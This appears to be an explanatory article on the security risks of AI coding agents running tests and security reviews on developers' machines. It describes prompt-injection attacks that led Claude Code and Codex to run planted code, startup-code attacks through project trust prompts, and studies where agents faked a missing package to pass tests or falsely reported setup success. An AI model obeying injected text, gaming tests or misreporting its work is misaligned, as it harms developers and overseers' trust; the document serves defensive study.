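# Security Risks of Running Code When AI Agents Test or Review Software

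## What happens when an AI agent runs a test?

Programmers find out whether software works mostly by running it, and AI coding agents now do much of this work for them. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, extracts commands from that text, runs them on a real computer and returns the results to the model. The harness also controls which commands need a person's permission.

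Much of what an agent runs is tests. A test is a short program that calls part of a larger program with a known input and compares the result with the correct answer. For example, a test might give a sales-tax function a price of 100 and a rate of 20%, and report a failure unless the function returns 120. Testing is a kind of dynamic analysis, which means running code and observing what it does. Static analysis means examining code without running it, such as by reading it or using a tool to scan it for known mistakes.

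A test is a program, so when it runs, it can do whatever the account it runs under can do. Running code to find out whether it is safe therefore exposes the system to the very risk being checked. *SandboxEval* (2025), which presents a method for checking whether a system is fit to run untrusted generated code, lists unit tests (tests of one small piece of a program) among the usual ways to check model-written code and notes that running them carries the risks of untrusted code.

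### One small task, step by step

Suppose a developer's small Python project reads a shop's orders from a spreadsheet and stores them in a database, but gets the dates wrong, turning 3 April into 4 March. The developer asks an agent to fix the date function and show with a test that the fix works. Anthropic's *how claude code works* divides such a job into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, phases that blend into one another.

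The agent starts by reading the repository, the folder that holds the project's files and their history. At this stage, the harness only opens files and passes their text to the model, so none of the project's code runs. But the text can still cause harm later through prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Injected text in a project description or code comment can change what the agent decides to run.

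The agent next installs the dependencies, the third-party code that a project downloads and uses. This project needs a spreadsheet reader and a database driver, so the agent runs pip, Python's standard installer. According to pip's *Secure installs*, a default install "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". This is because some packages arrive as source code that the user's machine has to build first, and the build instructions are themselves a program supplied with the package. In older projects, that program is a file called setup.py. Other packages arrive as wheels, ready-made archives that pip only unpacks, and a pip option restricts an install to wheels. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* cites Christopher Ariza, who reported in 2026 that 454 of the top 1000 packages in Python's public registry still ship a setup.py. The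 file runs less often than that count suggests, since many of the same packages also come as wheels.

A wheel can also install code that runs later. Python's documentation warns that startup lines left by an installed package run every time Python starts, "regardless of whether a particular module is actually going to be used". In April 2026 Python's governing body, the Steering Council, accepted a proposal to phase out one form of startup line in favor of a more structured one, but its announcement, *PEP 829*, says the broader threat model stays much the same.

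The agent often chooses the libraries, so the developer may never have heard of them. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 tasks that didn't mention dependencies. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version of a library in 29% of the runs that counted, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Neither agent declared an outdated Python package, mainly because both used an install command that looks up the newest release. Most of the outdated versions were for GitHub Actions, a service that automates build and test jobs, where all 60 runs declared one. These figures don't measure attacks, because an outdated library is very different from a malicious one, but they show that a model can choose third-party code from memory. Sharma and colleagues point out that the agent then immediately builds and runs on top of that code.

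The agent then writes the test, perhaps ten lines that call the date function with "03/04/2026" and check that the result is 3 April. The model wrote this code itself, and none of it runs until the agent starts pytest, a popular program for running Python tests.

The pytest command runs code from libraries, the project and the model before it begins a single test. According to pytest's *Writing plugins*, the program first loads its built-in parts, then every plugin registered by an installed third-party package, unless the user has switched this off. Then it loads the project's conftest.py files, which hold shared setup for the tests and which pytest finds by name. After that it looks for the tests, which requires importing the files they are in. Python runs a file's statements the first time other code imports it, according to the Python tutorial. The agent's test file therefore runs from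 top to bottom and imports the project's order-handling code, which imports the database driver. If the order-handling file opens a database connection in its first lines, outside any function, the connection opens during this import. Asking pytest only to list the tests triggers the same imports.

Suppose the test then runs and fails. The harness passes the error message to the model, which edits the date function and runs pytest again, along with its plugins and setup files. Any of the code that has just run could have written part of the error message, so the message is a second way for prompt injection to reach the model.

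### Why a test has the user's rights

On Linux, every running program is a process with numeric IDs that identify a user and that user's groups. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks those IDs against the file's permissions. According to the Linux man page *credentials(7)*, a process that starts another one passes on copies of its IDs. The developer's terminal starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python runs the test. Unless one of these steps has been set up to give up rights, the test has the same rights as the developer, so it can read the developer's private keys and delete personal files.

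A new process also gets a copy of its parent's environment, the list of named text values that every process carries, as Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* describes. Developers commonly keep access keys for cloud services there, along with connection strings, which hold a database's address and password. Inherited credentials are passwords, keys and connection strings that a program can use because they are present where it runs. The test can also use the developer's network access without a password. Its connections come from the developer's own machine, so they can reach an internal company server that a stranger on the internet could not.

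Tests can have access to credentials and the user's files for legitimate reasons. A test of database code needs a connection string, and a program that couldn't open its user's files would be of little use. Security specialists use the term "arbitrary code execution" when an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. Attackers usually have to find a flaw in a program to do this, but an ordinary test run gives the same ability to everyone whose code it runs.

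### Hostile code, mistaken code and the wrong target

What goes wrong in a run can come from three quite different sources.

The code an agent runs during a test may be malicious. It can come from a dependency, from a change that an outsider has proposed to the project, or from the model itself. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, stresses this last route in *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*. If a model follows instructions from an untrusted source, the code it writes is also untrusted, however reputable the model. The team examined a data-analysis tool that turned users' questions into Python and ran it, and they got past the tool's filter for dangerous operations.

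Code can also do harm by mistake. The agent in the example might add a step that deletes temporary files after each test, but get the folder's path wrong. The step runs with the developer's permissions, so it would delete any files in the wrong folder that the developer could delete.

The last source is correct code run against the wrong database. Many test suites empty their database tables before each run so that every test starts from the same state. This is good practice with a database made for testing. But if the connection string in the environment points to production, the live system and data that real users depend on, the same code erases the shop's orders. Nobody could find this problem by reading the test, because the mistake is in a setting elsewhere on the machine.

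Code written by other people and code written by the agent can each cause harm, either by mistake or through an attack. A reputable library can have a destructive bug, and prompt injection can turn the agent's own test into an attack.

### The problem before agents

Running unvetted code is an old problem. Universities have long used automatic graders, which run students' homework and compare the output with the expected answer. A grader may run programs by hundreds of beginners on a machine that also holds the answer key and everyone's marks. These programs often get stuck in endless loops, and more rarely a student uses one to look for the answer key.

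The problem entered AI research with language models in 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Earlier evaluations had often compared the text of a model's program with a reference solution, which fails when two different programs do the same thing. The researchers ran the programs instead. They generated 200 programs per problem, or 32,800 for one pass through the set, far more than anyone would read. OpenAI's main model solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt at each, so much of the code that ran was broken.

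The researchers treated this as a security risk for two reasons: public code has unknown intent, and generated code is often incorrect. These correspond to the hostile and mistaken code described above. They did not mention the risk of running code against the wrong target, probably because HumanEval's problems were standalone functions with no live database in reach. They built a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and resources a running program can reach. It was meant to stop the programs from changing the host machine, persisting on it, reading sensitive material or sending data out. OpenAI then published the evaluation code with the line that executes generated programs "deliberately commented out", according to the instructions in its *human eval*, so that users would read the warning about sandboxes before enabling it.

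### What agents changed

HumanEval's programs ran on a system built for that purpose, but a coding agent often works on the developer's own computer, which also holds the developer's access keys and other projects. The agent can write a test, run it, read the result and revise within minutes, and one person can run several agents at once.

The order of events has also changed. Programmers used to at least type a new test themselves before running it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives an example in which someone asks for a like button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result. The code has already run by the time the person checks it.

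The harness's settings determine how much a person sees before a command runs. An approval prompt is a request from the harness for a person to allow a command before it runs. Under automatic approval, a model or classifier decides instead. The table lists the main settings from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, starting with those that require approval prompts most often.

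| Who decides | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person, for nearly every command | Manual mode: only reading goes ahead without a prompt | `untrusted`: only known-safe read commands go ahead without a prompt |
| A person, but not for edits | `acceptEdits`: file edits and simple file commands inside the project also go ahead | `untrusted` with a writable project folder |
| A person, only when a command needs to leave the sandbox | Manual mode with the sandbox set to auto-allow | `on-request`, the standard preset |
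| A model | `auto`: a classifier reviews actions | `auto_review`: a reviewer agent handles requests to leave the sandbox |
| Fixed limits, with no questions | `dontAsk`: only tools approved in advance | `never`, with the sandbox still on |
| Nobody | `bypassPermissions`: nearly everything runs | `never` with full access: no sandbox, no prompts |

Anthropic recommends the last of its modes only for isolated containers and virtual machines, and OpenAI labels its counterpart "not recommended".

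The default settings probably matter more than the range of options, since many people never change them. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions normally start in auto mode, which according to Anthropic's *permission modes* "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". The sandbox is optional. Codex relies on the sandbox instead. In a project under version control, its standard preset lets the agent run commands in the project folder without asking, with the network off. Under either default, the test of the date function would normally run before anyone had read it. A developer who switches to Manual mode is asked first, but the command to approve is still just `pytest`, even if the files it runs have changed since the last time.

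## What does running code reveal that reading it cannot?

Running code shows what a program actually does, though only for one input on one machine. An agent that only reads the code avoids the damage a test run can do, and it can still catch many mistakes. But it has to work out what the program would do with every possible input, on a machine whose library versions and settings mostly don't appear in the code.

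### Whether the dependencies load

Most simply, running a program shows whether it starts. In the example of the shop's orders, the agent installed a database driver. A static tool can confirm that the driver's files are in the right folder, but the import will still fail when the program runs if the driver needs a system library that the machine lacks or a different version of another package.

In *SetupX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how far the results of reading code and running it can differ. They had eight AI systems set up 100 Python projects, each in a fresh container, an isolated environment that shares the host machine's kernel. One system, EnvBench, judges its own success with a static tool that scans the code for imports with no matching installed package. 90% of the projects passed that scan, but only 38% passed when a separate agent tried to import the dependencies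 inside the container. This agent had instructions to report a problem whenever in doubt, but a second agent had to confirm each problem by running its own commands. The 38% appears to be EnvBench's overall pass rate, which also covered test suites and documented commands, so some projects may have failed for reasons other than imports.

EnvBench had the largest gap, but two other specialized setup tools also reported success rates that were at least 23 percentage points too high. Their signals, such as an install command finishing without an error, showed little more than that the setup had not crashed. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) presents another setup system, which treats a set of packages that look compatible as only a candidate. The system tries installing and importing the packages in a temporary environment, keeps the results, and discards the environment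 before the agent starts work.

### Whether a suspected flaw is real

Language models that read code often report flaws that don't exist. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined thousands of these false alarms. About 15% of those from one tool, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, arose because it missed branches in the program or incorrectly traced how data moved through it, and so analyzed paths the program could never take. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but running the code rules it out, since a program can only follow paths that exist.

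Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, asked the model GPT-5.2 to judge security either from a program's source code or from a trace, a record of what the program did with a particular input. It was right 61% of the time from the code and 88% from the trace. It wrongly flagged about half of the secure cases when it read the code, compared with 24% when it read the trace. The comparison somewhat favors running the code, because the inputs came from a benchmark's ready-made security tests. A real reviewer would first have to find an input that exposes the flaw.

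Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early experiments in which models such as GPT-4 only read the Firefox browser's code and raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla later built a harness in which an agent writes a test case for a suspected flaw and runs it. Many copies of the agent worked in parallel on temporary virtual machines (simulated computers), each searching one file. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, this work led to fixes for 271 security bugs in Firefox 150, including 180 that Mozilla rated high severity. Models had also become much better since the early experiments, so running the code doesn't explain all of the improvement. Still, Mozilla considers the ability to create and run reproducible tests the key feature of such a harness.

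*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure at Anthropic. The team puts the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. The agent reads the code to look for possible flaws, runs the program to test whether they are real, and writes a report with steps for reproducing any flaw it finds. All 112 Firefox bugs that the team reported using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned out to be real.

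That record depends on the type of flaw. The team mostly looked for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and a tool called AddressSanitizer reliably detects these while the program runs. Many other flaws don't trigger an alert like this. If the shop's website showed one customer another's orders, nothing would crash, and somebody would have to recognize that the output was wrong.

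Agents are now good at triggering known flaws. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Claude Code with the model GLM-5.3 succeeded on 84.5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce real vulnerabilities.

Reading still helps an agent decide what to run. Carlini and colleagues' agent found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that appears only when a frame has more than 65,000 sections, while a frame of normal video has a handful. Researchers had long tested FFmpeg on millions of randomly generated files without exposing the flaw.

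### Flaws that nobody suspected

An ordinary test checks an example a programmer thought of, so it tends to miss cases the programmer overlooked. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that should hold for all valid inputs. For example, saving data to a file and loading it again should return the same data. A testing tool then generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule.

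*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, evaluated an agent built on Claude Code. The agent read a Python package's code and documentation, inferred rules from them, then wrote and ran tests of those rules. If a test failed, the agent considered whether the package or the test was at fault before writing a report. It produced 984 bug reports on 100 popular packages, covering 933 modules, at an average cost of $5.56 each.

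After a model scored all the reports and the lowest-scoring fifth were removed, two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 from the rest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%, and the two reviewers often disagreed before settling on a verdict. When the reports were ranked with a better scoring guide, 18 of the 21 with top scores were valid.

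One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. A function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. It subtracted nearly equal numbers, which caused a rounding error that is easy to miss when the formula looks correct. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, so the researchers traced the cause themselves and wrote the correction that NumPy adopted.

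Running code can't settle whether its behavior is intended. In another report, the agent correctly found that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. It took this for a bug, but the maintainers replied that the behavior was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar.

### Whether a fix works

Le and colleagues also tested what kind of feedback helps a model repair insecure code. GPT-5.4 mini wrote programs and revised them over five rounds, and the researchers measured its progress with hidden tests of both function and security. In one version of the experiment, another model read each program and commented on its security. The share of programs this reviewer judged secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that passed the hidden tests didn't rise.

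In another version, a model attacked each program in a sandbox and based its feedback on what the program did. The share of programs passing the hidden tests rose from 61% to 87%. Gains were smaller when agents worked on whole projects, with the share of tasks passing the security tests rising by three to five percentage points. The results of running code also have to be judged correctly. When the attacking model had to specify the correct outputs in advance, the score on the hidden tests fell slightly, probably because some of its expected answers were wrong.

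There is good evidence that agents often run more tests than they need. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bugs from open-source Python projects. In some attempts, they told the agents not to run tests and left the projects' dependencies uninstalled. Claude Code and Codex fixed nearly as many bugs this way, with an average difference of 1.25 percentage points that could easily be chance, and Claude Code took about half as long. When the researchers blocked Claude Code's test commands on 100 of the bugs, it fixed 63, compared with 67 with no restrictions.

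These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the bugs came from well-known projects and had written descriptions. More importantly, the researchers ran the benchmark's own tests to find out which fixes worked. A strong model can often write a correct fix without running anything, but someone still has to run the code to learn which fixes are correct.

More careful reading can narrow the gap between reading code and running it. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models had to write out their assumptions, trace the program's steps and state a conclusion, which made their judgments of code up to 11 percentage points more accurate without running it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that such methods take little effort because nobody has to set up an environment, but that they can be less reliable and can respond to a patch's style instead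 of its behavior. Careful reasoning also improves tests. In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), an agent's success rate rose from 61% to 68% when it worked out inputs and expected outputs before writing tests.

### What a passing test leaves open

A passing test shows only that the program gave the expected result in the case tested. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, between 81% and 100% of the failed fixes from Claude Code and Codex had passed the checks the agent chose to run. A poorly chosen test can also make a real flaw look harmless, as happened in one review of pandas, a Python data-analysis library.

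*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in research software. It gave an agent a scientific paper, its code and a nearly empty virtual machine, and asked it to set up everything a particular experiment needed. A hidden program then ran a short version of the experiment. Five models made 255 attempts and failed 181 of them. In 102 of the failures, the agent chose to stop before reaching any time or step limit. It reported success in 60 of these and partial success in 32.

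Nearly all of these agents had tested something. In 86 of the 102 cases, the agent ran a substantial part of the software but tested the wrong thing or too little of it. In the other 16, it ran only a superficial check, such as importing a library or displaying a help message. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. It installed the project's own library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The paper's experiment used a real language model and needed another package, which the agent had not installed, so the experiment failed on an import.

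A passing test is even weaker evidence if the agent has changed what it is testing. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small projects that required a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. An agent using SetupX cheated to make the tests pass in all 16 runs that had no rule against it, typically by writing a fake version of the package. When its instructions explicitly banned this, it still cheated in 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler harness that combined a ban with a clear way to stop and report the problem, none of the 16 runs ended in cheating.

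An uneventful run doesn't prove a program safe, because the harmful part may activate only with an input, date or setting that the test never used.

### Reading, isolated runs and the developer's machine

Most of this evidence for running code comes from isolated environments. Zhou and colleagues used containers, Mozilla used temporary virtual machines, and Wang and colleagues used isolated cloud machines, partly because capable agents make it easier to run unsafe research code. Developers can therefore get most of the benefit of execution without running unfamiliar code next to their own files and credentials. The degree of isolation varied. Carlini and colleagues' container had no internet access, while Maaz and colleagues' agents could go online.

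The developer's machine has the advantage of holding the settings and connections that the software really uses. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that security failures often come from configuration, login systems and infrastructure that source-code analysis can't observe. An isolated run also misses these failures unless someone reproduces the conditions that cause them. Building a working environment for every project takes effort, which may tempt developers to use their own machines, where everything already works.

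Prompt injection remains a risk even when the agent only reads, as CSIS also warns. If the agent can't run commands, injected text can't make it start a program, but it can still lead the agent to approve bad code.

| Choice | What it can find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Suspicious code and likely mistakes, including on paths that tests rarely reach. It can't confirm that the program starts or that a flaw is real. | The agent's judgment, through prompt injection |
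| Run in isolation | Whether dependencies load, whether an input triggers a flaw and whether a fix passes its tests. It misses problems that depend on live settings or data. | Anything inside the environment, plus any network or credentials it can use |
| Run on the developer's machine | The same things, plus problems specific to that machine's settings and connected services | The developer's files, inherited credentials and internal network, and any production system within reach |

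## When does reviewing code turn into running it?

A developer who asks an agent for a security review probably expects it only to read the code, as human reviewers mostly do. But an agent normally keeps its other tools during a review, including the one that runs commands. If the agent can't settle a question by reading, it can write and run a small test, which runs the suspect code with the developer's permissions.

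Vendors' descriptions of these features can add to the misunderstanding. In August 2025, Anthropic added a `/security-review` command to Claude Code. In its announcement, *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, Anthropic said Claude would "search your codebase for potential vulnerabilities" and explain any it found, but didn't mention that Claude might run the code.

The command sends the model a long prompt, which Anthropic publishes as *security-review.md*. In a 2026 version, one copy of the model looks for flaws in the latest changes, and other copies then check whether each finding is a false alarm. Anthropic instructs the checking copies to only read the code and not use the shell. It is unclear whether the prompt included that instruction in 2025. However, another part of the prompt encourages testing, since it describes the highest level of confidence as a certain route to an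 attack, "tested if possible". Anthropic also instructs the model to ignore flaws in files used only for tests, although those files run with the developer's permissions whenever the tests run.

An instruction like this influences which commands the model tries to run, but only the harness can stop one from running. The prompt file begins with a list of allowed tools, mainly for reading files and viewing the project's history, but this list may not block other tools. Anthropic says that in its toolkit for building agents, a list of allowed tools approves those tools in advance, and any other tool "is still available to Claude". If the list works the same way here, the model can still try to use the shell, and the permission mode determines what happens next.

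Claude Code's plan mode can mislead users in a similar way. It is for studying a project before changing it, and it normally blocks edits to the source code until the user approves a plan. But Anthropic explains that Claude still "runs shell commands to explore" in this mode, and such commands can run the program without changing any source file. By default, a classifier reviews these commands instead of a person.

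### What Checkmarx found in 2025

Checkmarx, a company that sells code scanners, tested the new command soon after its launch. In its study, *Bypassing Claude Code*, the researchers Ori Ron and Dor Tumarkin gave Claude Code various pieces of flawed code to review and watched what it did. Checkmarx released the study on 9 September 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *AI-powered code-security testing may amplify risks in complex scenarios, researchers warn* (2025).

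It did well on simple flaws, and it also found a logic mistake in a website where people could comment on articles. When a user asked to delete a comment, the program deleted it before checking whether it belonged to that user, so anyone with an account could delete other people's comments. Checkmarx, which sells traditional static analysis tools, acknowledges that such tools usually struggle with flaws like this.

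Claude Code's review dismissed a real flaw involving pandas, the data-analysis library, as a false alarm. A program can have pandas filter a table using a condition written as text, and an attacker who controls that text may be able to make pandas run commands on the computer. Claude Code suspected this problem from reading the code and found descriptions of it on GitHub. It then wrote tests to check, but they used a simpler, more general attack than the one that works on pandas, and the attack failed. Claude Code concluded that the descriptions must be wrong or out of date.

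The agent was on the right track after reading the code, but a badly chosen test misled it. The developer took on the risk of running code and got a worse answer.

In another experiment, Ron and Tumarkin planted harmful code. Claude Code recognized a basic version, which had the harmful part in a settings file, and flagged it. The researchers then made the code harder to recognize and spread it across several files. Claude Code again found it suspicious, so it wrote a test to see what the code did. The test assembled the pieces into a working attack and, once the user had confirmed the command, ran it. The attack only opened the calculator, a common harmless stand-in for malware, but it could have done anything the developer's account allowed.

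Claude Code did roughly what a curious human analyst would do with suspicious code, but it did so on the developer's desktop. Malware analysts normally use a disposable machine for this.

Code can also have effects during a review when nobody has planted an attack. The researchers wrote a short function and named it with a few random letters, which gave no hint of its purpose. To find out what it did, Claude Code wrote a test that called it. The function connected to a database with credentials inherited from the developer's Windows login, which appeared nowhere in the code. It then queried the version of the database software and wrote the result to a file. The query was harmless, but Checkmarx points out that the function could just as well have been a migration, which changes a database's structure or contents.

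The researchers also got the agent to approve plainly dangerous code by adding misleading comments. The damage in that case was a false verdict, which a reader could have noticed only by reading the agent's explanation as well as its summary.

Checkmarx describes individual cases without giving success rates or naming the model, and its researchers designed several of them to confuse the agent. One case is enough to prove that a security review can run the code under review, but these cases can't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

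Models have also improved since. In Checkmarx's later test, *Unearned Confidence*, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether two old security fixes in OpenEMR, a medical records system, were sufficient. Checkmarx now describes the models' reviews as surprisingly solid, but Opus 4.6 wrongly called one fix insufficient because it overlooked a protection that is on by default. It suggested two ways around the other fix, and the researcher had to run them to establish that one worked. When the researcher then falsely told the model that this attack had failed, it explained convincingly why.

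Checkmarx has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of AI reviewers. According to CSIS, Anthropic's later code-security product could severely affect the core business of Checkmarx and similar companies. This interest is a reason to be careful with Checkmarx's broader judgments about how far to trust AI reviews, but it matters less for the observation that Claude Code ran the code, which others can check.

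Most of its advice also applies without its products. Developers' machines shouldn't have access to production by default, and test code shouldn't have access to production passwords. Companies should configure agents to require a person's confirmation for risky actions, but expect people to confirm some they shouldn't. They should also set up their monitoring to catch malicious code on developers' machines and test servers. Restricting access to production is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it works even when both the agent and the person have been fooled.

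### A security test that started the attack

In the Checkmarx experiment with planted code, a person confirmed the command. Ten months later, on 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf published a demonstration that the same kind of attack could work against Claude Code and Codex with no person involved. Milanov and Khlaaf are researchers at the AI Now Institute, a research organization that is often critical of the AI industry.

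The researchers started with a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library that looks up geographic locations. They added a harmful program, along with files meant to make the agent treat that program as part of the project's normal security checks. Then they asked each agent to "Perform security testing on" the folder. The agent explored the files, judged the program safe and useful for the task, and ran it. This let the attacker run arbitrary code on the machine where the agent was working.

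None of geopy's own code used the added program, so calling the library's functions would not have set it off. A developer would have set it off by asking an agent to check the library first as a precaution.

The researchers ran both agents with automatic approval and added no plugins or special configuration. Claude Code ran in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex ran with GPT-5.5 and auto-review. The researchers had developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes.

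In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognized that the added files weren't part of the official geopy, and Opus 4.8 found an inconsistency in the program, but both ran the program anyway. When the researchers directly asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the code contained a prompt injection, neither found it.

In the demonstration, the researchers asked the agent for security testing, which often involves running programs. They describe the task as just reviewing the code, but an agent could reasonably read the request as permission to run the project's own checks. The result would be more troubling if they had asked the agent only to read the code.

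The researchers also don't report a success rate. They repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but don't give the number of attempts or failures. An attack that works one time in twenty is still dangerous if many people review the same library, but it calls for a different response from one that nearly always works.

Milanov and Khlaaf stopped once their program was running. They didn't try to escape from a sandbox, gain administrator rights or reach other machines. The AI Now Institute argues that an attacker who can run code inside a sandbox may find a way out, and it cites earlier flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox.

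This matters especially for Codex, where auto-review doesn't examine commands that stay inside the default sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The researchers don't specify whether their program stayed in the sandbox. If it did, auto-review probably never examined the command, rather than misjudging it. The program would also have been unable to use the network or write outside the project and temporary folders. That would still be arbitrary code execution, but its consequences would be much narrower than in a standard installation of Claude Code, where the sandbox is optional.

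In a summary of Milanov and Khlaaf's work, the AI Now Institute advises organizations not to use agents at all in sensitive areas such as cyber defense and critical infrastructure, because models can't reliably separate instructions from untrusted data. Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf AI agreed that models have this weakness but disagreed with Milanov and Khlaaf's broad conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli argued that the danger comes from a particular setup, in which one process has untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to a sensitive environment, with only a classifier as protection.

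The demonstration better supports Mahammadli's narrower reading. It shows that a model's judgment is a poor last line of defense against a hostile library. It doesn't show that agents are useless for defense when somebody separates those powers. Mozilla's work on Firefox, which used temporary virtual machines, is strong evidence that agents can be very useful in that case.

### Code that starts before the first request

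A project can also start code automatically, without the agent deciding to run it and before the user has asked the agent for anything.

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, a coding agent usually asks whether to trust the folder. Saying yes can also apply the project's own settings, some of which start programs. People may think they are only allowing the agent to read the files.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes how a project can get Codex and Claude Code to run its code without a response from the model or approval of a command. Codex lets a project define helper programs that connect the agent to outside tools and data, and it started such a helper as soon as the user trusted the project. Claude Code runs some standard tools at startup to learn about the project, and the researchers changed a setting so that it ran a program from the project instead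 of one of those tools.

Neither a better model nor a classifier that reviews the model's commands would make a difference here, because the harness starts the code without involving the model.

Codex already had a partial defense. It asks users to approve hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session, and it asks again if a hook's definition changes. The researchers therefore looked for an attack that didn't use hooks, and found one. They also warn that approving a hook doesn't cover the contents of any script the hook starts. They offer a search command for finding suspicious settings, but caution that an empty result doesn't prove a project safe, because an attacker needs only one hiding place that the reviewer misses.

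Datadog Security Labs recommends treating the decision to trust a project as equivalent to running its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Datadog sells a product that monitors coding agents, so it benefits from concern about them, but following this advice doesn't require buying anything.

Criminals already plant commands in software projects for developers' tools to run. In a campaign that Microsoft described, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects as part of a job application. The code editor Visual Studio Code then ran a task defined in the project. In another case, malicious packages installed hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project in Claude Code.

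Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all started a project's helper programs once the user accepted the trust prompt. Claude Code's prompt used to warn about these programs and let the user decline them, but by the time of the study in May 2026, it only asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for helper programs defined in a project's main configuration file, though some kinds of session skip it.

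A developer who wants a review to find out whether a project is trustworthy may thus have to declare it trustworthy before the review begins. Codex helps somewhat, since depending on the setup it may stay in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

### Warnings, default settings and patches

Vendors can fairly reply that they have never promised to make hostile code safe. Claude Code displays a warning at startup that it can make mistakes, that prompt injection is a risk, and that users should run it only on code they trust. Anthropic also recommends using virtual machines to run scripts, particularly when outside web services are involved. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* describes the version of its security review that runs automatically on proposed changes as "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and suitable only for trusted changes. OpenAI advises running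 Codex with full access inside a development container only for trusted projects, because a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

The vendors disclosed the danger in these warnings, which are accurate. But limiting security reviews to trusted code conflicts with their purpose, since people ask for one largely because they don't yet know whether code is safe. A tool that is safe only on trusted code can still find accidental mistakes in a team's own work, which is probably its most common use. It can't safely be used to decide whether to trust a stranger's library, at least on a machine whose compromise would matter.

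There is some evidence that developers miss the warnings. Some who already used Claude Code were surprised when Checkmarx showed them its results, even though the tool was working as designed. This was an informal observation about an unknown number of people, but it is consistent with how Anthropic announced the feature.

The next reply is that the default settings require a person's approval first. This was a good answer to Checkmarx in September 2025. Anthropic wrote in its documentation at the time that "we require approval for bash commands before executing them", and Checkmarx conceded the point. A developer who read each request carefully could have refused to run the planted code.

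The reply is now out of date for Claude Code. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. When Milanov and Khlaaf published their demonstration five weeks earlier, in July, users had to turn on auto mode themselves. Anthropic made the change partly because users were approving 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many weren't reading them. That is a reasonable argument for automatic approval, but it also weakens the claim that asking first had been protecting people.

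The reply was never quite right for Codex, because its standard preset relies on the sandbox instead of asking for approval first. The sandbox addresses the criticism better than an approval prompt does, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a dangerous command. But it has to cover everything that runs, including any helper programs that start when the user trusts the project.

Vendors have patched some of the flaws. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry, who works for Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis tools, described several ways a malicious project could run code before the trust prompt appeared. A developer only had to start Claude Code in the project's folder. Some of these attacks worked through Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to a project, and others through Claude Code's project settings. Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains development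 tools had a very similar Git problem in 2021, long before coding agents.

Anthropic stopped running the Git command that Nizry had first used, but version 2.0.50 still ran other Git commands too early, and one of them allowed the same kind of attack. Anthropic had fixed all the reported problems by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71.

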